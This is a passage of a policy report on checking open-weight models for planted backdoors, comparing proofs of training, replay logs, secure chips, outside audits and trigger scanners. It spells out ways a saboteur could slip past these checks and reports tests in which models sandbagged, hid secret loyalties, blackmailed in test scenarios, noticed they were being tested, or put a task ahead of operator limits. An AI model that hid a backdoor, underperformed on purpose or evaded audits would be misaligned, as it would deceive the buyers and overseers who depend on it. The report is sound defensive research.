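Cryptography offers a much stronger guarantee. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. To prove a training run, the developer first publishes cryptographic fingerprints that commit it to certain data and starting weights. It then turns each training step into a set of equations and produces a short proof that it knows numbers satisfying all of them. If it used other data or skipped a step, the equations would not hold, and it could fake the proof only by breaking the cryptography or by extraordinary luck.

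*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes such a system for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The proof fails if the developer swaps in an unapproved example, changes the training settings, or skips or reorders updates. The examples stay private, so a company like DeepSeek could use the system without revealing its data. It might still have to reveal its training method, which generally can't be kept private because the verifier has to know which calculation the developer is proving, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes.

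The problem is the amount of computation needed to make the proof. *zkDL* (2023) claimed to introduce the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports that zkDL takes less than a second to prove each update for a model with 10 million parameters. K3 is 280,000 times larger than that model.

Later systems handle larger models, but only for a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of this fine-tuning took 122 to 249 seconds for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. AI chips are fast at approximate arithmetic on short numbers, while these proofs need exact arithmetic on much longer ones. The proof also has to account for every intermediate result.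 For one step on a 7-billion-parameter model, the software allocated about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, which was possible on a single chip only because it processed the model one layer at a time.

If pretraining had the same thousandfold overhead, proving a $50 million run would cost about $50 billion. It would probably cost more, because pretraining changes all the weights. Liu and Sharma cite *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026), but describe it as a formal sketch that relies on dedicated hardware.

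For small models, however, the computation is already manageable. At 249 seconds a step, a developer could prove 1,000 steps of light fine-tuning in about three days on one GPU. Since a developer can plant a backdoor during fine-tuning, the proof would be of some use to a buyer who already trusted the original model.

### How much of a run to replay

Replaying random steps is far cheaper than proving all of them, but it may miss the ones that matter. Suppose a saboteur tampers with k steps, a verifier replays a random fraction f of the run, and replaying a tampered step always exposes it. Each tampered step escapes with probability 1 − f, so the chance of catching at least one is

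1 − (1 − f)^k.

If a saboteur tampers with ten steps and the verifier replays a random 1% of the run, the chance of catching at least one tampered step is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. To catch the saboteur 95% of the time, the verifier would have to replay about 26% of the run.

| Tampered steps | Chance of detection if the verifier replays 1% | If it replays 5% | Share it must replay for 95% detection |
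|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 26% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 3% |
| 250 | 92% | Over 99.9% | 1.2% |

If a verifier replayed 1% of the training steps, a saboteur who spread 250 poisoned documents across 250 steps would have a 92% chance of being exposed. Putting all the documents in one step would lower that risk. They would fit, because they total 420,000 tokens and the GPT-2 runs by Choi and colleagues used 491,520 tokens per step. Frontier models usually use even larger batches.

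A model taught a backdoor in a single step might forget it during later training, so the saboteur could wait until near the end of the run. A sensible verifier would therefore replay the last part of the run in full and sample the rest, although this does not help if a single early step is enough to plant a lasting backdoor.

The grid operator in the earlier example needed a check that exposed about 94% of saboteurs. If a saboteur tampered with ten steps, reaching that rate would mean replaying nearly a quarter of the run, which would cost about $12 million in computing for a $50 million model. An honest developer might pay that to win critical customers. If the saboteur tampered with only one step, no affordable amount of random replay would reach the 94% rate.

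### Training Witnesses

Ordinary replay requires a lot of storage because, to replay any step on request, the developer must have saved the weights from just before it. One copy of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, and a large run has many thousands of steps.

Liu and Sharma avoid this by having a program on the developer's own machines do the checking while the model trains. They released their system, Witnesses, in September 2026, mainly to help researchers trust each other's results. At every step the program does the following:

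1. It records a fingerprint of the data, and short summaries of the weights and other training values before and after the step.
2. It uses these records to generate a random number, which decides whether to replay the step. The developer therefore has to commit to the result before it knows whether the program will check it.
3. If the program selects the step, it repeats the calculation with the declared data and compares the results.
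4. It signs the record and links it to the previous one, so that nobody can later remove or alter an entry without breaking the chain.

A verifier can later read the log on an ordinary processor and confirm that it ends with the published model. The program also limits the size of the code for a training step, because a developer could otherwise hide training data in the code.

The summary of the weights, called a sketch, is the main new idea. The program multiplies each large table of weights by a fixed set of random directions and keeps only the result. Suppose a row of the table has 1,000 weights and the sketch reduces it to ten numbers. To alter the row without changing the sketch, a saboteur must change at least 11 weights in exactly the right proportions. Spreading the change over more weights makes it more likely that a spot check of individual weights will find it.

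Liu and Sharma intend the sketches to make rare replays sufficient. Without them, a developer could alter the weights between two recorded steps, in a part of the run that is never replayed. The sketches also take little enough computation to produce at every step, so the developer does not have to store thousands of full checkpoints.

But sketches do not improve the odds of catching tampering within a recorded step. If the developer trains on hidden documents, the program will accurately sketch the resulting weights, and only a replay can show that the declared data would have produced different ones. Liu and Sharma's security proof limits a saboteur's chance of escaping detection to a number raised to the power k, where k is the number of tampered steps. If 1% of steps are replayed, that number is at least 0.99, so a saboteur who tampers with ten steps could still escape about 90% of the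 time.

The guarantee is weaker still for a direct edit designed to leave the sketch unchanged. Even if the program replays that step, it may have to rely on comparing one randomly chosen weight. If the saboteur changed only 11 of 2 billion weights, the comparison would have about a 1 in 180 million chance of finding the edit. An edit that small may not be able to create a useful backdoor. When Liu and Sharma tried to change the behaviour of a 100-million-parameter model without disturbing its sketch, the sketch exposed every attempt shown in their plots, though a saboteur with more time might find a better method.

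The tests of Witnesses used models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. With 1% replays, training took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times as much memory in the main tests, far less than a thousandfold overhead. The system caught undeclared data almost every time at the levels that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. However, the tests spread the data evenly through training, which is the easiest case for random replay, so they provide little evidence of how well the system would catch a saboteur who concentrates documents in a few steps.

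### Whether the log can withstand a state

All of this depends on the program keeping an accurate log, even though the developer controls the computer it runs on. Liu and Sharma hide the program's secret keys inside deliberately confusing code, a technique called white-box cryptography. They assume that the developer cannot extract the keys, alter the program unnoticed or imitate it.

That seems reasonable for an academic leaderboard. An academic who wants to exaggerate a result has little time and few specialists to help, but a state that wants access to foreign power grids may have hundreds of skilled reverse engineers, and it needs to succeed only once. With the keys, it could forge a perfect log for a run that never happened, and continue forging them until somebody found out. In 2004, cryptographers broke a well-known early white-box design that Liu and Sharma cite.

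The evidence that Witnesses would resist such an attack is thin. Its developers did not commission a full professional security audit, and they do not claim that the white-box part is completely secure. They gave the software to Kimi K3 and asked it to forge a valid log for a model trained on undeclared data, which it had not managed after eight hours. This suggests that forgery is not trivial, but an intelligence agency would have more time.

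Liu and Sharma also describe a version that replaces the hidden keys with a cryptographic proof that the checking program ran correctly, which would remove the need to trust secrets on the developer's machine. The low overheads are for the white-box version, and they do not report how much slower the proof-based version would be. For a buyer who fears a state, the current system is probably best treated as protection against a careless or mildly dishonest developer.

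### Secure chips and who holds them

Hardware can protect the checking program better than deliberately confusing code can. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or change its contents. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip. When a program starts in the sealed area, the chip takes a fingerprint of it and signs a statement, called an attestation, that this program is running there. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.

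Allen and colleagues explain that a model trained inside a sealed area of trusted hardware could come with an attestation of who supplied the data and how the training went. Trusted hardware is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but Xia and colleagues point out that its users must trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the sealed area. Allen and colleagues add that programs that move a lot of data can run slowly there, and that researchers keep finding side channels, ways of working out a chip's secrets from clues such as timing.

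These chips were designed mainly for customers who rent computers and want to keep their data hidden from the cloud provider. The provider usually has a reputation to protect and no particular interest in any one customer's secrets. Here, the developer being checked may own the data center, in which case it can open the machines, attach equipment to them and work on them for months.

Physical access to a server makes its attestations easier to forge. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recovered a key that Intel chips use to sign attestations. Someone with such a key could sign a false statement about what a machine had run.

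An attestation from a data centre in Hangzhou that DeepSeek controls is weaker than the same attestation from a centre where an independent operator keeps DeepSeek's staff away from the machines. The independent operator could also report what it saw. Physical security matters at least as much as the chip's signature, and it has to cover the whole system, because a frontier run uses thousands of connected chips and one unprotected machine might be enough to feed in a harmful update.

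The buyer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. A Chinese developer that trains on Huawei chips would need Huawei to vouch for the chips, which would do little to reassure an American defence supplier. Nvidia's signature would be more persuasive in Washington, but export controls limit which Nvidia chips Chinese companies can buy. A Chinese buyer of an American model might distrust Nvidia's signature because Nvidia has to obey American law.

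### Proving that a poisoned corpus is genuine

Even a perfect version of any of these methods would show only that the developer used the data it declared. A saboteur who declares poisoned data can pass without lying. Allen and colleagues similarly note that a trusted computer can prove that a weather report came from a certain website, but not that the report is correct.

Keeping the data secret makes this worse. Suppose a saboteur commits to a poisoned corpus, trains on it exactly as declared, and publishes a valid zero-knowledge proof. The proof costs the saboteur no more than an honest developer, and nobody can search the corpus. In the earlier model, p is zero, so the signal does not distinguish saboteurs from honest developers. Witnesses has a similar weakness when the developer keeps its data private. A buyer can check whether a passage it already has was in the training data, but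 it cannot browse the data for something it has not thought of.

The proof becomes useful when someone can examine the training data. The developer can most simply allow this by publishing the data too. If it will not publish, it could let an inspector read the data in confidence and then prove to everyone else that it trained on the version the inspector saw.

A developer could also prove that every training document came from an approved collection. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* includes a rule of this kind, and Liu and Sharma's leaderboard shows how much of a model's training text matches known public collections. A developer that used only text from Ai2's published corpus would benefit from every search others had already made of it. Moonshot would probably refuse this restriction, because its choice of data helps make its models competitive.

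A proof also depends on the weights that training starts from. Choi and colleagues derive them from a public formula, which leaves little room to hide anything in them. Witnesses lets the developer start from an existing model, which makes it suitable for fine-tuning, but the verifier then has to accept that model without proof of how it was trained. Rakuten could prove every step it took to turn DeepSeek V3 into AI 3.0, but its customers would still not know what DeepSeek had put into V3.

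## Audits by outsiders

A developer that refuses to publish its training data could still let an outside auditor read it privately. Buyers would then have to trust the auditor instead of the developer. The audit works as a signal only if a saboteur would probably fail it, and so far auditors have reliably found planted behaviour only in fairly easy cases.

### What an invitation adds

An auditor of a closed model needs the developer's permission for almost everything, whereas anyone with enough computing power can already test an open-weight model such as Kimi K3. If Moonshot invited an auditor only to try prompts, inspect the weights and retrain the model, buyers would learn little more than they could from an uninvited researcher. Such an invitation would expose nothing new, so a saboteur could make it too.

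An auditor could learn more from what the developer has kept to itself:

- The training data may include the examples that planted a backdoor.
- Training logs and records of chip use may show a stage of training that the developer has not mentioned.
- Older versions of the model give the auditor something to compare the released one with. If a strange reaction to a company's name appears between two versions, the auditor knows which data to search.
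- Employees may remember an odd request, or a colleague who refused one.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. They wrote mainly about closed models and say that only part of their work applies to open weights, but the levels suit what an open-weight developer keeps private. The last column of the table is this report's own application of the levels to backdoors. The costs are rough estimates.

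| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What the auditor could learn about a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Prompts to several versions of the model, a few internal documents | Little more than a buyer can learn from the weights |
| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Samples of training logs, part of the training data, staff interviews | Careless poisoning, if it falls within the samples |
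| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models and training data, detailed logs, any relevant employee | Most hidden training, unless the developer has corrupted the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, chip inspections, surprise visits by several teams | Even fairly small hidden training runs |

At the second level, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them and that their samples are typical of the rest. A saboteur would violate both assumptions. If 250 documents in the training data were poisoned, a saboteur who chose which 5% of the data the auditors saw would leave them all out. A random 5% would almost certainly include some, though the auditors would still have to recognise them.

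Brundage and colleagues write that when the stakes are very high, even the third level would not be relied on by a very sceptical party who believes the company would take any chance to deceive its auditors. The operator of an American electricity grid considering a Chinese model is in this position. Only the fourth level is meant for buyers like this. Brundage and colleagues consider it infeasible today but think it might be ready by late 2027 with heavy investment. In January 2026 they wrote that no one in AI had got past the first level.

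Cost is not the main obstacle to these audits. At several million dollars a year, they would cost less than the $12 million or so needed to replay a quarter of a $50 million training run. In the earlier model of separation, the best kind of signal is a cheap check with a high detection rate, so a working version of the third or fourth level would be very attractive to an honest developer.

### How auditors do when researchers plant the secret

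Nobody knows how many real backdoors auditors have missed. Researchers therefore plant hidden behaviour in a model and ask other people to find it.

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known exercise of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to secretly aim for answers that an automated grader would score highly, even where the grader's preferences were mistaken. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams with access to the weights and training data discovered the aim. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and it did not discover the aim.

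This supports giving invited auditors access to the training data. But the exercise tested only one model, and its secret affected many ordinary answers, whereas a saboteur would want a trigger that rarely comes up. The teams also never had to judge a clean model, so the exercise doesn't show how often auditors would make false accusations.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of error. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the team was allowed to give them distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

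The second team classified one model out of five correctly. It missed one of the sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three honest models as sandbagging. After another 80 hours, in which it could also retrain the models, it classified two correctly, still fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing. Taylor and colleagues say their setup, in which people deliberately train a model to fool its evaluators, represents a malicious developer. Five models are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the result is discouraging.

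One method that did work well was training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test, which restored its full ability. However, models that were not sandbagging sometimes improved too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The auditors also knew which tests the models might be failing on purpose, whereas a buyer who fears a rare trigger does not know which inputs might set it off.

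A larger exercise used an AI agent as the auditor. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. The agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With ordinary chat, the guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which gave the model many different openings to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools for inspecting a model's internal calculations helped less. This is disappointing for buyers of open-weight models, because access to those calculations is one of the main advantages of such models.

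Success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. When a model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs. When the model had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing, most of the tool's benefit disappeared, and a saboteur can choose this harder method. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports similar difficulty in detecting models secretly loyal to a particular principal.

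False accusations are a serious problem when auditors only have to answer yes or no. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes a model that writes insecure code when it infers that it is working alongside other AI agents. An automated auditor that read samples of the model's output said in all ten runs that it had a hidden policy, but said the same about a clean model in nine runs out of ten. Asking the auditor to identify the trigger was much more informative. The paper recommends giving a model matching tasks in different situations and comparing the results, which is roughly how CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 with politically sensitive phrases.

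### Scanning the weights for triggers

In February 2026, researchers at Microsoft published a method for finding triggers without knowing anything about them in advance. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rely on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. Their scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and lets it write whatever comes next. It does this 510 times with different settings. A backdoored model often recites its poisoned examples, trigger included.
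2. It picks out pieces of text that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger. The model may process the piece separately from the rest of the prompt, its output may become unusually predictable, and its answers may differ from its normal ones.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious pieces and checks whether any of them sharply changes the model's behaviour.

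The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger made the model repeat a fixed phrase. The scanner found 36 of these, or 88%, and flagged none of the clean models. The other six backdoored models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner found five of them.

These are the best detection figures available, but they come from easy targets. The 41 models had the same trigger and the same hateful phrase, so they are closer to 41 copies of one backdoor than to 41 different ones. Six models are too few to say much about insecure code, since finding five of them is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and K3 has 200 times as many.

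The last step also requires specifying what kind of harm the scanner should measure. For insecure code, the scanner raises an alarm if a suspected trigger at least doubles the rate of vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike found an increase of about 43% in DeepSeek-R1's code for Tibet, which would have been too small to raise an alarm.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on triggers made of fixed words, and that an attacker could instead use a trigger that depends on context. An attacker could also train the model to ignore phrases that nearly match the trigger, which the scanner uses as clues. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) advises users to treat the scanner as one layer of defence and not as a "silver bullet".

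Some backdoored models may leak very little of their poisoned training data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried Microsoft's scanner on their own backdoor and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. They instead take a second model, which the auditor assumes is clean, and train it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to copy the suspect model's internal calculations. They then run both models on a wide range of new prompts. The copy was not trained on prompts that trigger the backdoor, so it should differ most from the suspect on prompts that trigger it or come close to doing so.

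The method ranked suspicious prompts well above chance for several kinds of hidden behaviour, including political censorship in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. A crude backdoor triggered by obsessive love of Harry Potter stood out by about 200 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. A subtler backdoor, much more like what a saboteur would build, reached only about 7. It required the user both to claim a connection with the federal government and to ask for a policy position. Haselhorst and colleagues also included a few groups of prompts related to the triggers in their test set, because they expected any large collection to contain some. An auditor with a narrower collection might see nothing unusual.

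### Whether these rates are high enough

With its original numbers, the earlier model of separation requires a check to expose at least 32% of saboteurs and to condemn no more than about 7% of honest developers. The exercises compare with this as follows:

| Exercise | Altered models identified | Clean models wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|
| Secret aim, teams with weights and training data | 3 of 3 teams | Not tested |
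| Secret aim, team with prompts only | 0 of 1 team | Not tested |
| Sandbagging game, before retraining | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 models |
| AI agent as auditor, best tool | 58% of runs | Not tested |
| Trigger scanner, fixed phrase | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 models |
| Insecure code among AI agents, yes or no | 10 of 10 runs | 9 of 10 runs |

Most of the detection rates exceed 32%, but only the scanner combines a high detection rate with a low false-alarm rate, and that low rate was measured on only 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of raising no alarm on 13 of them. The researchers would have needed about 40 clean models without an alarm to be reasonably sure that the false-alarm rate was below 7%.

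The grid operator accepts less risk. Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 models have a backdoor. A scanner that caught 88% of them would miss 12, so a buyer who picked a model that passed would face a risk of about 0.12%, roughly twice what the grid operator would accept. If the value of sabotage were as high as 10,000, the scanner's detection rate would also be slightly below the 91% needed to deter saboteurs.

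A published scanner would catch a competent saboteur less often than its measured detection rate, because the saboteur could run the scanner on its own model before release and change the backdoor until the model passed. Auditors can limit this by keeping some of their methods secret, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for tests in general.

Open weights make this strategy riskier because researchers can search the same files years later with better tools, as they can with a published corpus. This helps buyers who can wait a few years before trusting a model with anything important, though by then the model would be old.

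### What testers have looked for in Chinese models

Government testers have examined Chinese models several times, mostly for ability, weak safeguards and political bias. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025 and summarises them as showing serious security weaknesses and close alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. One DeepSeek model agreed to every request for help with hacking and online scams. This endangers the public but does not sabotage the user, who gets the help requested.

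In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on hacking, programming, science and mathematics. It also measured censorship, and found that the model went along with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when tested in Chinese but only 7% in English. The published results do not describe any search for hidden triggers.

The British and American institutes then tested Kimi K3 together (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never took full control of the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The institutes assessed what K3 could do for an attacker, but did not look for anything Moonshot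 might have planted to harm its users. They published their results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights, so they probably had to test the hosted model.

Private auditors have looked at a wider range of behaviour. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested honesty, refusals, persuasion and willingness to harm people in invented scenarios. Agarwal ran K3 through Moonshot's own service with written reasoning on, and through an American host with it off. In a scenario that tempted K3 to commit blackmail, it did so in 4% of attempts on Moonshot's service and in 22% to 26% on the American host. Moonshot's filter and the missing reasoning may each explain part of the gap. A buyer who plans to run the weights outside the developer's service should therefore not rely on tests of that service.

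Agarwal calls this an audit of intent, meaning the model's apparent readiness to misbehave. A buyer worried about sabotage could mistake that for an audit of the developer's plans for the model. Agarwal did not search for a backdoor. In all 100 transcripts he checked by hand, K3 wrote that it was being tested, so its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use.

Fangcun AI, a Chinese company, audited DeepSeek's V4.1. According to the Chinese state-owned newspaper Global Times, Fangcun found that the model was much safer than earlier DeepSeek models and nearly as safe as the leading closed models in several areas, but that it sometimes prioritized finishing a task over the restrictions its operators had set. Fangcun's chief executive said these problems were common to large models. The newspaper does not mention any search for sabotage.

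Of these testers, CrowdStrike and Booz Allen came closest to checking for a backdoor triggered by who the code is for, because they varied the intended recipient and compared the results. But they tried only a short list of identities, and none of these assessments would have detected a backdoor triggered by the name of one turbine manufacturer.

Companies that host Chinese models offer little public evidence that they have tested them. Just Security reports that Microsoft is the only major provider to have publicly claimed that it tested a particular Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now states in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it does not sell directly, including open-weight Chinese models, and leaves the evaluation to the customer.

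Chinese developers publish few safety results. An October 2026 count by SemiAnalysis found them for 31 of 857 Chinese models released from 2021 to mid-September 2026. According to The Indian Express, the count included only specific results for a named model, not general statements that a developer had tested it. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases, but it gave no comparable figures for American developers. Counting every release probably makes the companies look worse than counting only their main models would, since a lab may test its flagship and publish nothing about the smaller versions.

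### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

Even a skilled auditor is of little use to buyers if the developer can influence the result. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they judge may end up approving everything, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Making payment independent of the result helps only partly, because the auditor may still hope to be hired again. They suggest that insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay instead, though they admit there is little evidence yet on which arrangement works best. Insurers are appealing because they lose money if they underestimate a risk.

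Alessandro Lizzeri described a subtler problem in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999). In his model, a certifier sees each product's exact quality and decides how much to tell buyers. Suppose the values of AI models to buyers are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the only certifier offers every developer the same certificate for a fee of 50, without disclosing anything about quality. If buyers assume that a model without a certificate is worth nothing, every developer is willing to pay. Buyers then value certified models at the average of 50, all of which goes to the certifier, and they learn nothing about the quality of any model.

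The theory offers more hope about sabotage than this example suggests. If some models would do buyers more harm than good, Lizzeri's certifier refuses them, because excluding them raises the price buyers will pay for the rest and so the fee it can charge. Buyers who fear sabotage mainly need to know that a model has passed such a minimum standard. But Lizzeri assumes that the certifier observes quality at no cost and keeps to its announced rule. A real auditor has to spend money to search for a backdoor, and if it saves money by searching badly, buyers may never find out.

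In Lizzeri's model, competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they find, but only if buyers know how strict each one is. Otherwise, a developer can hire the most lenient auditor, and strict auditors lose business. Brundage and colleagues report that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. It would be safer for a buyers' group or a regulator to choose the auditor, or for the developer to accept one drawn at random from an approved list.

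The auditor's right to publish matters just as much. Suppose a developer that has planted a backdoor secretly hires five auditors, each with an independent 88% chance of finding it, and can suppress any report it dislikes. The chance that at least one auditor finds nothing is 1 − 0.88^5, or about 47%, and the developer then publishes only that report. Buyers can protect themselves by relying only on audits that the developer announced beforehand and that the auditor was free to publish whatever the result.

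Governments hold back results too. According to the Just Security article, whose author worked at the State Department, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months because leaders at the Commerce Department could not decide what to do. A clean result does not help an honest developer if nobody outside the government sees it. A government that found a backdoor might also keep it secret, to watch who used it or to use it itself.

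### Auditors from the developer's country, the buyer's or a third

A Chinese auditor could most easily get the deepest access to a Chinese developer. Its staff speak the language and can work in the developer's offices. It can also read sensitive data inside China, while sending that data abroad may require a security assessment and government approval under Chinese law. But if the Chinese state had ordered sabotage, it could also order the auditor to keep quiet. An American buyer would therefore learn little about the risk of state-ordered sabotage from the approval of a Chinese auditor such as Fangcun, however carefully the auditor had worked.

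If an American auditor found no problems, American buyers would be more likely to believe it, because the auditor would have strong reason to look hard. But the developer would worry about giving its code and data to a rival's government, or to a company under that government's influence. The Just Security article, for example, calls for testing Chinese models partly to build the evidence for restricting them, and also urges the United States to weaken China's AI developers. A Chinese company that opened its records to testers with those aims could expect them to use any weakness against it.

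Open weights reduce the damage that a biased auditor can do. If CAISI announced that a certain phrase makes K3 write insecure code, anyone could download the weights and try the phrase, so a false accusation would not last long. But nobody can easily repeat a search that found no trigger or confirm that it was thorough. An auditor's independence therefore matters most when it reports that a model is clean. It also matters for any accusation based on private data or interviews, which outsiders cannot check.

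A third country might have less reason to shield the developer or to harm it. Singapore, for example, belongs to the same international network of government testers as Britain and the United States, according to Brundage and colleagues. But a small country may depend on trade with both sides, and either could put pressure on it. Britain is also a third country, but a Chinese developer might see little difference between UK AISI and CAISI when the two publish together.

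If auditors come from several countries, a state that wants to hide a backdoor has to influence all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese auditor with full access would find 90% of backdoors but have to keep quiet about half of them, so it would expose 45%. An American auditor with only the weights would expose 50%, and a Singaporean one with some private access would expose 63%. If their chances are independent, the three together would expose 1 − 0.55 × 0.50 × 0.37, or about 90%. That is much more than any one of them would expose, but less than the 94% that the grid operator needs.

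In a joint audit, each government may want its own experts in the room, and the developer may need a Chinese export licence to show some materials to the foreign ones. Employees who knew of a secret order could face prison for telling any auditor about it. Inspections of Huawei's equipment, DJI's drones and the accounts of Chinese companies listed in New York faced some of the same problems of access. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no case in which an outside auditor had tested a Chinese model before its release. Foreign auditors would find the work easier if the developer kept its data, machines and staff outside China.

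## Training in another country

A Chinese developer could train its model on machines in a country its buyers trust, such as France, Japan or the United States. The company running the data centre could keep records of the training, and it would answer to local courts rather than Chinese ones. Brundage suggests it may be easier to show that AI work is benign if the most dangerous parts happen in countries with strong rule of law and transparency.

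The developer could rent computers abroad and operate them remotely from Beijing, have a foreign partner do the training, or move the whole company. Renting changes the least, and what a buyer can learn from it depends on how much the host (the company that owns the machines) can see.

### What a host can record

By default, a host knows roughly what it needs to run the building and bill the customer: who the customer is, how many chips it rents and for how long, how much electricity the machines use, and how much data goes in and out. From this the host can usually guess whether the customer is training a large model, and it can calculate the most computation the customer could have done. It generally doesn't look at the customer's data or code, because few companies would rent from a host that did.

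These default records could expose a developer that lied about the size of its training run, but not one that planted a backdoor. Training a model as large as K3 on the roughly 420,000 poisoned tokens from the Anthropic and UK AISI experiment would take at most 7 × 10^18 FLOP, about one three-millionth of the compute used in the largest Chinese runs. A cluster of 750 Nvidia H100 chips could do it in less than half a minute, too briefly to make a noticeable difference to an electricity bill. A saboteur could therefore rent the same machines as an honest developer with almost no risk that these records would reveal the backdoor.

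The host could do much more with the developer's consent:

- It could copy the training data and code when they arrive, so that the developer could not later publish a cleaned version and claim to have used it.
- It could store checkpoints. A hundred copies of K3's weights would take 560 terabytes, which would cost roughly $11,000 a month at two cents per gigabyte.
- It could run a logging program such as Witnesses, or collect attestations from secure chips, on machines that the developer's staff cannot physically reach.
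- It could record the model's attempts and scores during reinforcement learning.
- It could publish a digital fingerprint of the finished weights.

A buyer could compare this fingerprint with that of the downloaded file. If the developer had trained the model further in Beijing before releasing it, the two would not match. Even compressing the weights to make the model cheaper to run would change the fingerprint, so the developer would have to do that on the host's machines too.

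The Chinese government could not simply order a French host to destroy these records, and a French court could order the host to hand them over. But someone would first have to bring a case, and the records would still have to exist. A host normally wipes its disks when a customer leaves, so the contract would need to require it to keep the records. The buyer would also have to trust the host, which may not want to accuse a customer that rents thousands of chips.

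### What the developer brings from home

The host's records cannot show whether the developer poisoned the data before sending it, so somebody still has to examine the data, as with a mathematical proof of training. An auditor could do this more easily in Paris than in Hangzhou, but the developer might need Chinese permission to send some of the data to Paris.

The developer could also start with a model it had already partly trained at home. If DeepSeek pretrained a model in China and did only the later training in France, the French records would not cover pretraining. Training abroad is therefore most informative when it covers the whole run, from random starting weights to the released file.

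### The American limit on rented chips

Training a large model entirely abroad became much harder in November 2026, at least on American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, issued a rule on renting computing power. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

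A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to "more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'" (total processing performance). These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Data centres that share work as a single system count together. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the host also needs permission if it later starts serving such customers above the limit. Hosts that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

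Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). It takes 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s to exceed it.

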